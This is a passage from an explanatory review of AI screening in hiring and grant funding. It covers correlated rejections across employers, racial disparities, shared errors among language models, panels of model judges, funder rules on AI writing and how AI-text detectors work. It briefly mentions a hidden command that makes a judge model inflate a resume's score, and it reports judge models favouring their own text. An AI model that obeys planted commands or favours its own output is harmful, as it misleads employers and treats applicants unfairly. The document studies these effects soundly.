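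The researchers calculated what chance would produce by using each position's actual rejection rate and assuming that decisions were independent. The observed figures were higher for every number of applications. A rough version of this calculation, using the average rejection rate of 41.8% for every position, gives 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. Independent decisions would produce the observed 4% for ten only if each position rejected about 72% of applicants. The 10% is firmer evidence than the 4% because it represents about 3,600 people, while the 4% represents about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

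The researchers also reanalyzed an older experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not all share a vendor. The share of applicants who heard from nobody was close to what chance predicts. With four applications, it was 28.9%, and chance predicts 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that clustering may therefore be distinctive of centralized screening.

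That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had made the fictitious resumes about equally attractive, which left employers few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ in quality, so employers who judged them separately and well would also reject many of the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, and Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence.

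The algorithms always give the same output for the same game results, so the researchers could test how applicants would have done at jobs they hadn't applied for. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 of them, or about 11%. An applicant recommended by 11% of the models who applied to ten positions at random would still have about a one in three chance of being screened out of all ten.

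In a more realistic version, applicants tried only models that shared applicants with those that had actually screened them. Each applicant had to submit 25 applications for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A positive recommendation would still only have led to review by a recruiter.

### Racial disparities that averages hide

A shared vendor can also repeat a group's disadvantage across employers. US regulators compare each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group. They call it adverse impact if the ratio is below four-fifths and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics' algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants,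 both above four-fifths, so the vendor's tools seem to pass.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the rule applies to each position separately. Suppose a vendor recommends 75% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for one job, and 35% and 50% for another. If equal numbers apply for each job, both groups average 55%, but the Black applicants' rate for the second job is only 0.7 times the white applicants' rate. In the real data, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications, respectively. If recommendation rates had matched the most successful group's, about 40,000 more applications would have passed.

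*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but the shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 31% and 19%. The summary also states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot establish this because it does not show whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

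### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers can choose from many language models to read resumes, but this makes their decisions more independent only if different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On questions with four options, when two of the 71 models tested were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options and 349 models were tested, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

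More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes suited 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because both are measured against the same human rating. If the human and the two models all made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5. Models from the same company were not detectably more alike on this task than models from different companies.

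In a simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of the 60 applicants. When all employers used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview, however many employers there were. If 20 employers each picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. That share was somewhat higher when they all used models from one company, or each company's latest model, but still far below 75%.

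Using a variety of models therefore helps applicants a great deal in this simulation, but the models' decisions are still far from independent. Not all of the 20% were rejected because of shared errors, though. The resumes came from three fields, including web development and finance, while every employer advertised the same job. All 20 employers could reasonably reject a finance consultant for a web development job.

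Those 20 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer ones, each from a different developer. The models chose between two candidates for a vacancy, given only each candidate's name, job title, degree, school, graduation year and a few skills. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, gender and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. By this measure, 17.3% of candidates were excluded, compared with about 1% if every model's preference were a coin flip and about half if all ten models were identical.

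The exclusion rate was only 5.6% for the same models before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Better screening probably explains most of the increase, since the post-trained models' decisions depended more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and job title fit the vacancy. Exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups and depended mainly on age, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Better screening can't explain these differences, because the groups' profiles were identical apart from the name and graduation year.

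In eight of the ten models, post-training lowered the chances of older candidates. Employers' use of different models therefore does little to protect older applicants. The models may have treated having the same job title 20 years later in a career as a sign of slower advancement, and a full career history could change that. Applicants could also leave out their graduation year, though the study did not test this.

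### If the number of jobs is fixed

In the example with ten employers, independent errors gave 999 of 1,000 good candidates at least one interview, but the employers can't hire them all if they have jobs for only half. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) builds this limit into a model. Every applicant has a true value, which employers can only estimate. Employers that share an algorithm all make the same error about an applicant, while those with separate algorithms each make their own. In both cases, employers adjust their standards until they fill every job, so the same number of applicants end up without a job.

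Suppose ten employers have 30 jobs each, and 500 good and 500 weak candidates apply to all of them. A shared screener passes half of the good candidates and a tenth of the weak ones, which fills the 300 jobs exactly. If each employer instead used an independent screener with the same accuracy and standard, over 800 people would get at least one offer, so the employers would have to raise the standard. The table shows the result, assuming that errors are normally distributed and applicants' preferences among employers are random.

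| | One shared screener | Ten independent screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates hired | 250 | 282 |
| Weak candidates hired | 50 | 18 |
| Share of good candidates without a job | 50% | 44% |
| People hired by their favorite employer | 300 | about 42 |

Independent screeners cut the share of good candidates without a job from 50% to 44%, not to one in 1,000. Even perfect screeners would leave 40% of them without a job, because there are 500 good candidates for 300 places. The people who get hired are happier with the shared screener, because anyone who passes gets ten offers and takes the best, whereas most people hired through independent screeners get only one.

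The more employers there are, the more they benefit from screening independently. Peng and Garg prove that, as long as extreme errors are rare enough, employers end up hiring almost only the best applicants. An applicant needs just one score above the standard, and over many attempts a better applicant's highest score is almost always higher than a weaker applicant's.

Extra applications also help less when employers share a screener, because each one gets the same evaluation. Peng and Garg consider this an advantage of shared screening, since people who can apply widely tend to be better off. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a market with a fixed number of jobs, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. Employers did best with each company's latest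 model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Accuracy can therefore matter more to employers than variety among models.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not shut more people out, because the number of jobs is fixed. They add that auditors may find discrimination more easily with only one algorithm to examine. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which Raghavan co-wrote, showed that employers can be worse off when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own methods.

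Screening the same way hurts employers because they lose the information a second opinion would add. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) illustrates this with two employers whose AI agents can each concentrate on CVs or on letters. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive. If both read the same material, the figure is 69%.

The assumption that employers fill every job can also fail. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models employers who see the same scores and choose whom to interview at the same time. Suppose ten employers can interview one person each, and the ten best candidates each have between an 80% and a 90% chance of passing. If all ten employers interview the top candidate, they make at most one hire in total. If each interviews a different one of the ten, they make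 about 8.5 hires on average.

An employer that expects many others to pursue the top-ranked candidates therefore does better by interviewing some people further down the list. It might interview the top tenth of candidates and the third tenth but skip the second. When many employers each have few interview slots and choose this way, they make nearly as many hires as a central planner could arrange. But they need to know how many others want the same candidate, and Baek and colleagues calculate that an employer could need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own records. The researchers recommend that hiring platforms share the information.

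### Learning one screener's taste

A shared screener may also give applicants more reason to write for it. Suppose a week spent studying what one screener scores highly adds 5 percentage points to an applicant's chance of an interview at each employer that uses it, while a week on a training course adds 1 point at every employer. If the applicant applies to ten employers with ten different screeners, studying one screener adds 0.05 interviews on average and the course adds 0.1. If all ten use the same screener, studying it adds 0.5 on average.

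This effect is inferred, not observed. The pymetrics data can't test it, because the algorithms scored applicants on games. Hedden and Raghavan find theoretical reasons for and against it. Even with ten different screeners, applicants might prefer to study the one their favorite employer uses rather than become slightly more attractive to all ten. They also have to find out which screener an employer uses. That may be easier than it sounds, since Bana told Smith that job seekers will probably learn more about employers' screening systems than researchers do.

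If the inference is right, shared screeners would make both applications and decisions more alike. Applicants who face ten screeners with different criteria have reason to write ten somewhat different letters, while those who face one shared screener all tailor their letters to the same criteria. But buying screeners from different developers may not give employers very different criteria, since all nine evaluators in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues rewarded closeness to the job advertisement.

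## Whether panels of different models reduce the pressure to conform

An employer can have several models evaluate each application and combine their scores or votes, an arrangement researchers call a panel. If each model favored different writing, a letter tailored to one would gain little from the others, and applicants would have less reason to write alike. A panel's effect on conformity therefore depends on how much the models' preferences overlap.

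### The case for panels

In early 2024, researchers who wanted a model to grade other models' answers usually chose GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024) instead tested a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to three sets of factual questions matched reference answers. The panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, scoring 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 against GPT-4's 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public's than GPT-4's was, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

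Panels could also weaken self-preference. On another set of questions, models that also served as judges rated their own answers more generously than the other judges did. In a panel of three, each judge determines only a third of the result, so its bias toward its own answers has less effect.

Part of the panel's lead came from how the researchers instructed GPT-4. When they told it not to overthink, its agreement on the first set of questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73, about the same as GPT-3.5's. On the third set, Claude 3 Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to. The questions also had reference answers, which cover letters don't have.

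### What averaging removes

Suppose the score that judge $j$ gives applicant $i$ has four parts:

$$s_{ij}=q_i+t_i+p_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

Here $q$ is the applicant's quality, $t$ is how well the letter suits a taste that all the judges share, $p$ is how well it suits a taste that only judge $j$ has, and $e$ is noise, which changes if the same judge reads the letter again. The average over $n$ judges is

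$$\bar s_i=q_i+t_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_{ij}+e_{ij}).$$

If private tastes and noise are independent across judges, averaging the scores of $n$ judges reduces the variance from these sources to $1/n$ of what it would be with one judge. Adding judges does not reduce the effect of the taste they all share.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, each of the other three parts has a variance of 0.5, and all four are unrelated. An employer shortlists the top tenth of applicants.

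| | One judge | Nine judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to quality | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of variance due to shared taste | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Mean quality of the top tenth | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The panel improves the shortlist. But the models' shared taste accounts for more of the differences between scores, because averaging removes much of the variation from other sources.

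Applicants therefore have at least as much reason to write for the shared taste. Suppose two equally good applicants write letters that suit the shared taste equally well. One then rewrites her letter and gains 0.5 points. The table shows her chance of outscoring the other.

| Who gives the extra 0.5 points | One judge | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge | 64% | 86% |
| Only one judge | 64% | 55% |

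A panel makes it nearly pointless to study one model's quirks, but only applicants who know which model an employer uses could do that anyway. Applicants don't need to know the model to write for the preferences that models share, and doing so helps them more reliably with a panel, because the result depends less on luck.

A panel also rewards real improvements more reliably. With nine judges, an applicant whose quality rises by 0.5 points also has an 86% chance of outscoring a previously equal rival, so the panel doesn't favor style over substance. But a chatbot can make a letter match the advertisement more closely in seconds, while earning a new qualification may take months.

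### Nine judges, two votes

The benefit of a panel depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error of $n$ judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective votes:

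$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, $m$ is 9/4.52, or about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here. In the example above, shared taste makes up a third of each judge's error variance, so $r$ is 0.33 and nine judges are equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three tests covered language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose the better of two hypotheses. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers.

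| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally alike. That isn't quite true, so Kohli also calculated effective votes for MNLI without that assumption and got 2.16 instead of 2.18.

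On the three inference tests, the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been. The best single judge matched it on MNLI and beat it on the other two. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel still did better there than a judge picked at random, which is consistent with the earlier success of panels. To pick the best judge, an employer needs cases with known answers, which it rarely has in hiring.

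The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, since judges can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by sorting questions into three levels of difficulty, which explained 7% of the gap on MNLI. Sorting them into ten levels explained 13.5%, so a better measure of difficulty might explain more.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. The average error correlation was 0.05 higher for pairs of models from the same company than for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

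When all nine models in the panel gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases. Employers should therefore be careful about treating a unanimous rejection by several models as conclusive.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the inference tests with 32 models. By the same measure, the larger panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The researchers also compared how the models' votes split with how people's answers split, and found that the 32 models described human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gave four to six and a half. But the researchers show that a panel can have varied errors and still be further from the human answers.

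They also found that the most accurate models do not make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the top models with weaker ones increased the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy, because the top models largely duplicated one another. But an employer would again need cases with known answers to find such replacements.

None of these tests involved applications. The closest evidence is the resume ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, where two models' errors typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Nine judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges. But errors in the human ratings inflate the correlation. If the human errors are as large as a model's, the true correlation between the models' errors is 0.3, and nine models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Two or three effective votes is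 therefore a reasonable guess for hiring too.

### How much taste the models share

Correlations between models' errors reflect shared taste along with every other reason for being wrong. The experiment by Pagan and colleagues measures taste more directly, because each candidate had letters from eleven models. When two evaluators prefer the same letter for the same candidate, the candidate's qualifications can't be the reason.

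The rankings that two evaluators gave a candidate's eleven letters had an average correlation of 0.63 when they saw only the letters, and 0.27 when they also saw the CV. If these correlations give the share of each evaluator's preferences that is common to all nine, averaging nine evaluators leaves a fraction

$$r+\frac{1-r}{9}$$

of the variance in a single evaluator's preferences. That is 0.67 with letters alone and 0.35 with the CV. Taking square roots, the typical advantage of a well-liked letter shrinks by 18% in the first case and 41% in the second.

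These are rough estimates. The evaluators came from only four companies, and a more varied panel might agree less. Some of the agreement may also reflect differences in how well the letters were written rather than shared taste.

Many of the experiment's published results are averages over its nine evaluators, so they also show what scores a panel of all nine would have given. Even in these averages, the best-liked letters had an advantage of 0.45 points when evaluators saw only the letter, and adding the CV cut it to 0.12. Showing a single model the CV therefore probably reduces the influence of style more than adding eight more models that see only the letter.

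A panel reduces self-preference. When evaluators saw the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, but the panel would have scored them only 0.10 above. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the drop is smaller, from 0.14 to 0.12, because the other evaluators scored its letters almost as high as it did.

An applicant could guess some of the features that raised scores across the panel. Besides closeness to the advertisement, all nine evaluators gave higher scores to letters that were longer, used longer words and sounded assertive when they saw only the letter. They all gave lower scores to letters with many paragraphs or a neutral tone. An applicant who writes a long, confident letter that follows the advertisement will therefore probably score well with a panel without knowing which models are in it.

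Whether an employer uses GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash or the panel makes little difference to the pressure to conform, relative to how far apart each scores strong and weaker candidates. GPT-4o mini rewarded closeness to the advertisement least (0.60 points) and Gemini 3.5 Flash most (1.10), but GPT-4o mini also gave strong and weaker candidates more similar scores. The average gap between the two groups was 1.28 points for GPT-4o mini, 2.59 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.89 for the panel. Divided by that gap, the reward for closeness was 0.47, 0.42 and 0.44 respectively.

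### Diluting a bias with random votes

Xu and colleagues report the most encouraging result for panels in hiring. To reduce models' preference for their own resume summaries over human-written ones, they had each model decide by majority vote with two small models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. This bias fell from 82% to 30% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 23% for LLaMA 3.3 70B, and from 72% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3.

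A simple calculation, which the paper does not make, shows how much of this could come from adding random votes. Suppose a model picks its own text with probability $p$, and the other two voters toss coins. Half the time the coins disagree, and the model decides. The other half of the time the coins agree and outvote it, and they favor the model's text in half of those cases. The majority therefore picks the model's text with probability

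$$\frac{p}{2}+\frac{1}{4}.$$

Bias is twice this probability minus 1, which comes to

$$2\left(\frac{p}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\right)-1=\frac{2p-1}{2}.$$

This is exactly half of the original bias, $2p-1$.

| Evaluator | Bias alone | With two coin tosses | With the two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 41% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 39.5% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 36% | 29% |

Coin tosses would account for 71% to 84% of the reduction. This comparison is approximate because the published figures come from a regression that adjusts for text quality, while the halving rule applies to the raw bias. The rest of the reduction may come from that adjustment, or from a slight bias in the small models toward the human summaries.

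The small models seem to have voted almost at random. Xu and colleagues used a regression to explain how each model chose between its own summaries and human ones, based on the source of the text and measures of its style and quality. The regression explained almost nothing about the small models' choices, with the usual measure of fit at 0.005 for one and 0.059 for the other, compared with 0.915 for GPT-4o. The small models may have behaved differently when they judged the larger models' summaries.

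Adding random votes to a judge's vote makes the outcome less accurate as well as less biased. If a model picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, a majority vote between the model and two coin tosses picks the better one only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues couldn't detect such a loss because both summaries in each pair described the same person, so there was no better candidate to pick. They showed that the vote was less biased, but not that it would select better people.

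A panel of three strong models would avoid that loss but could make the bias worse. Suppose GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 all favor AI-written summaries in general as strongly as each favors its own. If three judges with biases $x$, $y$ and $z$ vote independently, the bias of the majority is

$$\frac{x+y+z-xyz}{2}.$$

If three models with biases of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.72 against human-written summaries vote independently, their majority vote has a bias of 0.93. The bias increases because each model sometimes picks the human summary, but two of the three rarely do so at once. The increase is smaller if their votes aren't independent, and it disappears if the models always pick the human summary on the same pairs. A majority vote therefore removes a bias only when the models are biased in different directions.

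### Better ways to combine the votes

One judge that fails badly can distort a plain average. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives an application a single score, this is the ordinary median. If two judges give a resume 5 and 6 out of 10, and a hidden command makes the third give it 10, the average is 7 but the median is 6. The method tolerates any failure that affects fewer than half of the judges.

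Such failures happen without any manipulation. In data from 13 models, software could not read a usable score from 0.6% of replies on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and recorded a zero instead. When the researchers deliberately corrupted scores, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the average against one kind of corruption and far more accurate against extreme values. The average was better when the judges' errors were only random noise.

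The method does not correct for a taste that all the judges share, because Acharya and colleagues assume that properly working judges are right on average. If every judge adds a point for closeness to the advertisement, the median also rises by a point. The method also makes little difference when judges mostly agree. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models graded other models' diagnoses, and the median had no clear advantage over the average. The three were still consistently stricter than panels of human experts, and the researchers corrected for this by calibrating the models' scores against the experts' scores.

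Another approach gives less weight to judges that tend to repeat each other. Suppose two judges are near copies and both vote for a candidate, while a third votes against. A majority vote accepts the candidate, although there are really only two opinions, one on each side. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe such links between judges with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise, the best rule accepts when

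$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k\ge 0.$$

Each judge has a weight $a_j$, and each pair of judges has a weight $b_{jk}$ that applies when both vote yes. If the judges' votes depend on each other in the same way whether the right answer is yes or no, the pair weights are zero and a weighted vote is enough.

The researchers prove that a method that ignores these links and treats the judges as independent can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges it adds, even when every judge is better than chance. In the same case, the best rule's errors fall toward zero. In an ICML paper, Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that their method beat the classical ones on three real datasets covering relevance, toxicity and summaries, with six models as judges.

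How much an employer could gain is unclear. Kohli tried two established methods of combining votes, one of which weighted judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. At best, they closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which accounted for correlated errors, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test the magnet-based method.

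A rule that uses only the votes cannot separate quality from a taste that every judge shares. In the four-part model, an applicant with a quality of 1 whose letter gets nothing for shared taste receives, on average, the same score from each judge as an applicant with a quality of 0 whose letter gets 1 point for it. To tell them apart, the employer needs other information, such as interviews or later job performance. It could also measure each letter's closeness to the advertisement and subtract the reward for it, but this would penalize applicants whose letters are close because they fit the job.

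### Judges with different tastes

Adding a human reader may help more than adding another model. If a person and a model make independent errors of the same size, they provide two effective votes, as many as nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.44. If the person also doesn't share the models' taste, a letter that gains 0.5 points by appealing to that taste raises the average of the person and the model by 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a panel of nine models. Virginia Tech's pairing of one reader with one model could therefore reduce the pressure to conform more than a large panel of models would.

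This is the most favorable case for adding a person. People and models probably share some errors, since models learn from what people write. In Kohli's data, people's errors also appear to be correlated with each other, though less than the models' are. By the same formula, ten people had four to six effective votes on the inference tests. Human readers also have tastes that applicants can write for. Experts who rated college essays, for example, preferred varied vocabulary.

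All of these studies measured judges, and none told applicants that a panel would read their work. Researchers could test the effect of a panel directly by randomly telling applicants for the same job that their letters will go to one named model, to several, or to a model and a person. They could then compare how similar the letters in each group are to one another and to the advertisement. If models mostly favor the same kinds of writing, letters written for several models should be about as close to the advertisement as letters written for one, and letters written for a model and a person should be less close.

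Telling applicants that nine different models will read their letters might affect their writing less than one would expect. In experiments by Goergen and colleagues, people adapted to what they believed machines value in general, so applicants may write for the panel as they would for a single model.

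## Rules on AI writing and the detectors meant to enforce them

When applicants decide how much to use a chatbot, they have to consider the rules as well as their readers. Research funders publish the most detailed rules, and a paragraph that one funder allows can lead another to reject the whole application. Some institutions also use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

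### What funders allow

Some scientists began to submit unusual numbers of applications to NIH, in some cases more than 40 in a single round with the help of AI. In response, NIH (2025) announced that it would not consider an application original if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it. Since September 2025, NIH has also limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH uses detection software, and if it finds AI-generated text after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the government's Office of Research Integrity, withhold future awards or end the grant.

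The notice does not define "substantially developed", and NIH accepts AI help with limited parts of the work. In May 2026, NIH (2026) told researchers that they could use AI to polish text where the relevant policies allow it, and that they should clearly describe how they used it in developing an application. It warned that copying substantial portions of text with AI tools without disclosing it could be plagiarism. But disclosure doesn't make heavy use acceptable, so a scientist who reports that a chatbot drafted a section gives NIH a reason to refuse the application.

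The six-application limit probably does little to reduce the total number of applications. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If applicants average 1.5 applications each and those above the limit average nine, the limit would remove under 3% of all applications. A year after it took effect, NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, compared with the previous record of 33,640 from May 2026, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The agency does not attribute the increase to AI. To handle the volume, most of its review meetings discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half, so more applications depend on three reviewers' written assessments.

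NSF asks for less. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) only encourages applicants to disclose AI use. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) extended the definition of research misconduct to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with AI tools, but it doesn't make AI writing itself misconduct. The guide containing this definition is about to be replaced, and FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical societies, was still commenting on the draft replacement in November 2026.

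The European Research Council (ERC) is more permissive. In a position last updated in March 2026, the ERC (2023) accepts that researchers regularly use AI or help from other people to generate ideas, search the literature, and revise, translate or summarize text. It still holds the author fully responsible for the proposal, including any plagiarism.

In the UK, the charitable foundation Wellcome and the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), both distinguish substantive from minimal use of AI. Substantive use includes developing hypotheses or generating an abstract. Applicants don't have to mention minimal use, such as translating an application into English or cutting its word count. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive use. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence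 in application preparation and assessment* is worded more softly. UKRI expects applicants to be transparent and lists uses that they "could" declare. Both funders promise that a declaration will not affect the assessment. Both also forbid applicants from using AI to generate an application, or a section of one, without human involvement.

The table applies these rules to an abstract that a chatbot drafts from a scientist's notes and that she then revises.

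| Funder | May she use the abstract? | Must she disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | not if AI "substantially developed" it | NIH asks her to describe AI use |
| NSF | yes, if it is accurate and not plagiarized | encouraged |
| ERC | yes, on her own responsibility | no specific requirement |
| Wellcome | yes | required |
| UKRI | yes | expected |

Wellcome and UKRI have also signed a joint statement that differs from their own policies. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, seven UK bodies call it best practice to acknowledge any output from generative AI. It would therefore be best practice for a scientist who had a chatbot translate her application to say so, though neither Wellcome nor UKRI requires it.

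Most of these rules depend on how a text was produced, but a detector examines only the finished text. NIH wants the applicant's original ideas, and the UK funders want a person to be involved. A detector may flag a scientist who designed an experiment alone and asked a chatbot to write it up. It will probably miss one who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote every sentence unaided, even though that application seems less original under NIH's standard.

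### Medical schools and employers

Admissions rules on AI can change from one cohort to the next. AMCAS, the shared application service used by most US medical schools, required applicants in the 2023–24 cycle to certify that no part of their essays was the product of AI. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) reports that the 2025 application permits AI as long as the final essay is a true reflection of the applicant's own work and experiences.

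In the controlled tests, language models often chose AI-written summaries over human ones. If an employer scores resumes with such a model and then runs a detector on the shortlist, the wording that helped an applicant make the shortlist could also get them removed. Applicants would then have a reason to use a chatbot and disguise its writing.

### What reviewers may do

Funders are stricter with reviewers than with applicants. NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. NSF prohibits them from uploading any part of a proposal to a tool that the agency has not approved, because it can't control what happens to the text afterwards.

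The ERC's guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), require them to keep proposals confidential and to do the evaluation themselves. The second requirement rules out some uses of AI even when a reviewer runs a model on her own computer, where nothing can leak. She must not have it summarize the proposal, judge its novelty, draft the review or check whether the review has missed anything important. She may have it correct her grammar or, if the tool is secure, expand her own bullet points into paragraphs.

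This difference affects how long grant applicants will keep writing for human reviewers. A secure model would remove the confidentiality problem, and NSF's wording already leaves room for approved tools, but such a model would not satisfy the ERC's second principle. Some proposals already pass through a model for administrative purposes. Wellcome allows its staff to enter applications into protected AI tools to check, for example, whether they are eligible, but not to assess their quality.

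Funders also disagree about whether to look for AI writing. NIH searches for it with software. UKRI tells its assessors not to consider or speculate about whether an applicant used AI, and instead acts on allegations of misconduct. If it upholds one, it may reject the application, bar the applicant from applying again or reclaim unspent money.

### How detectors work and how accurate they are

Detectors look for statistical traces of a language model. One method relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. If a model gives the $i$-th of $N$ words a probability of $p_i$, the perplexity of the text is

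$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model. It is 2 if every word had a 50% chance and 100 if every word had a 1% chance. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their texts have low perplexity. The models also vary the length and structure of their sentences less than people do. But people can write predictably too, and applications encourage them to use stock sentences such as "I am writing to express my interest in the position", which have low perplexity whoever writes them.

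Two figures describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Making a detector more cautious about flagging text lowers both. Companies usually choose a low false positive rate, since a false accusation does more harm than a missed case.

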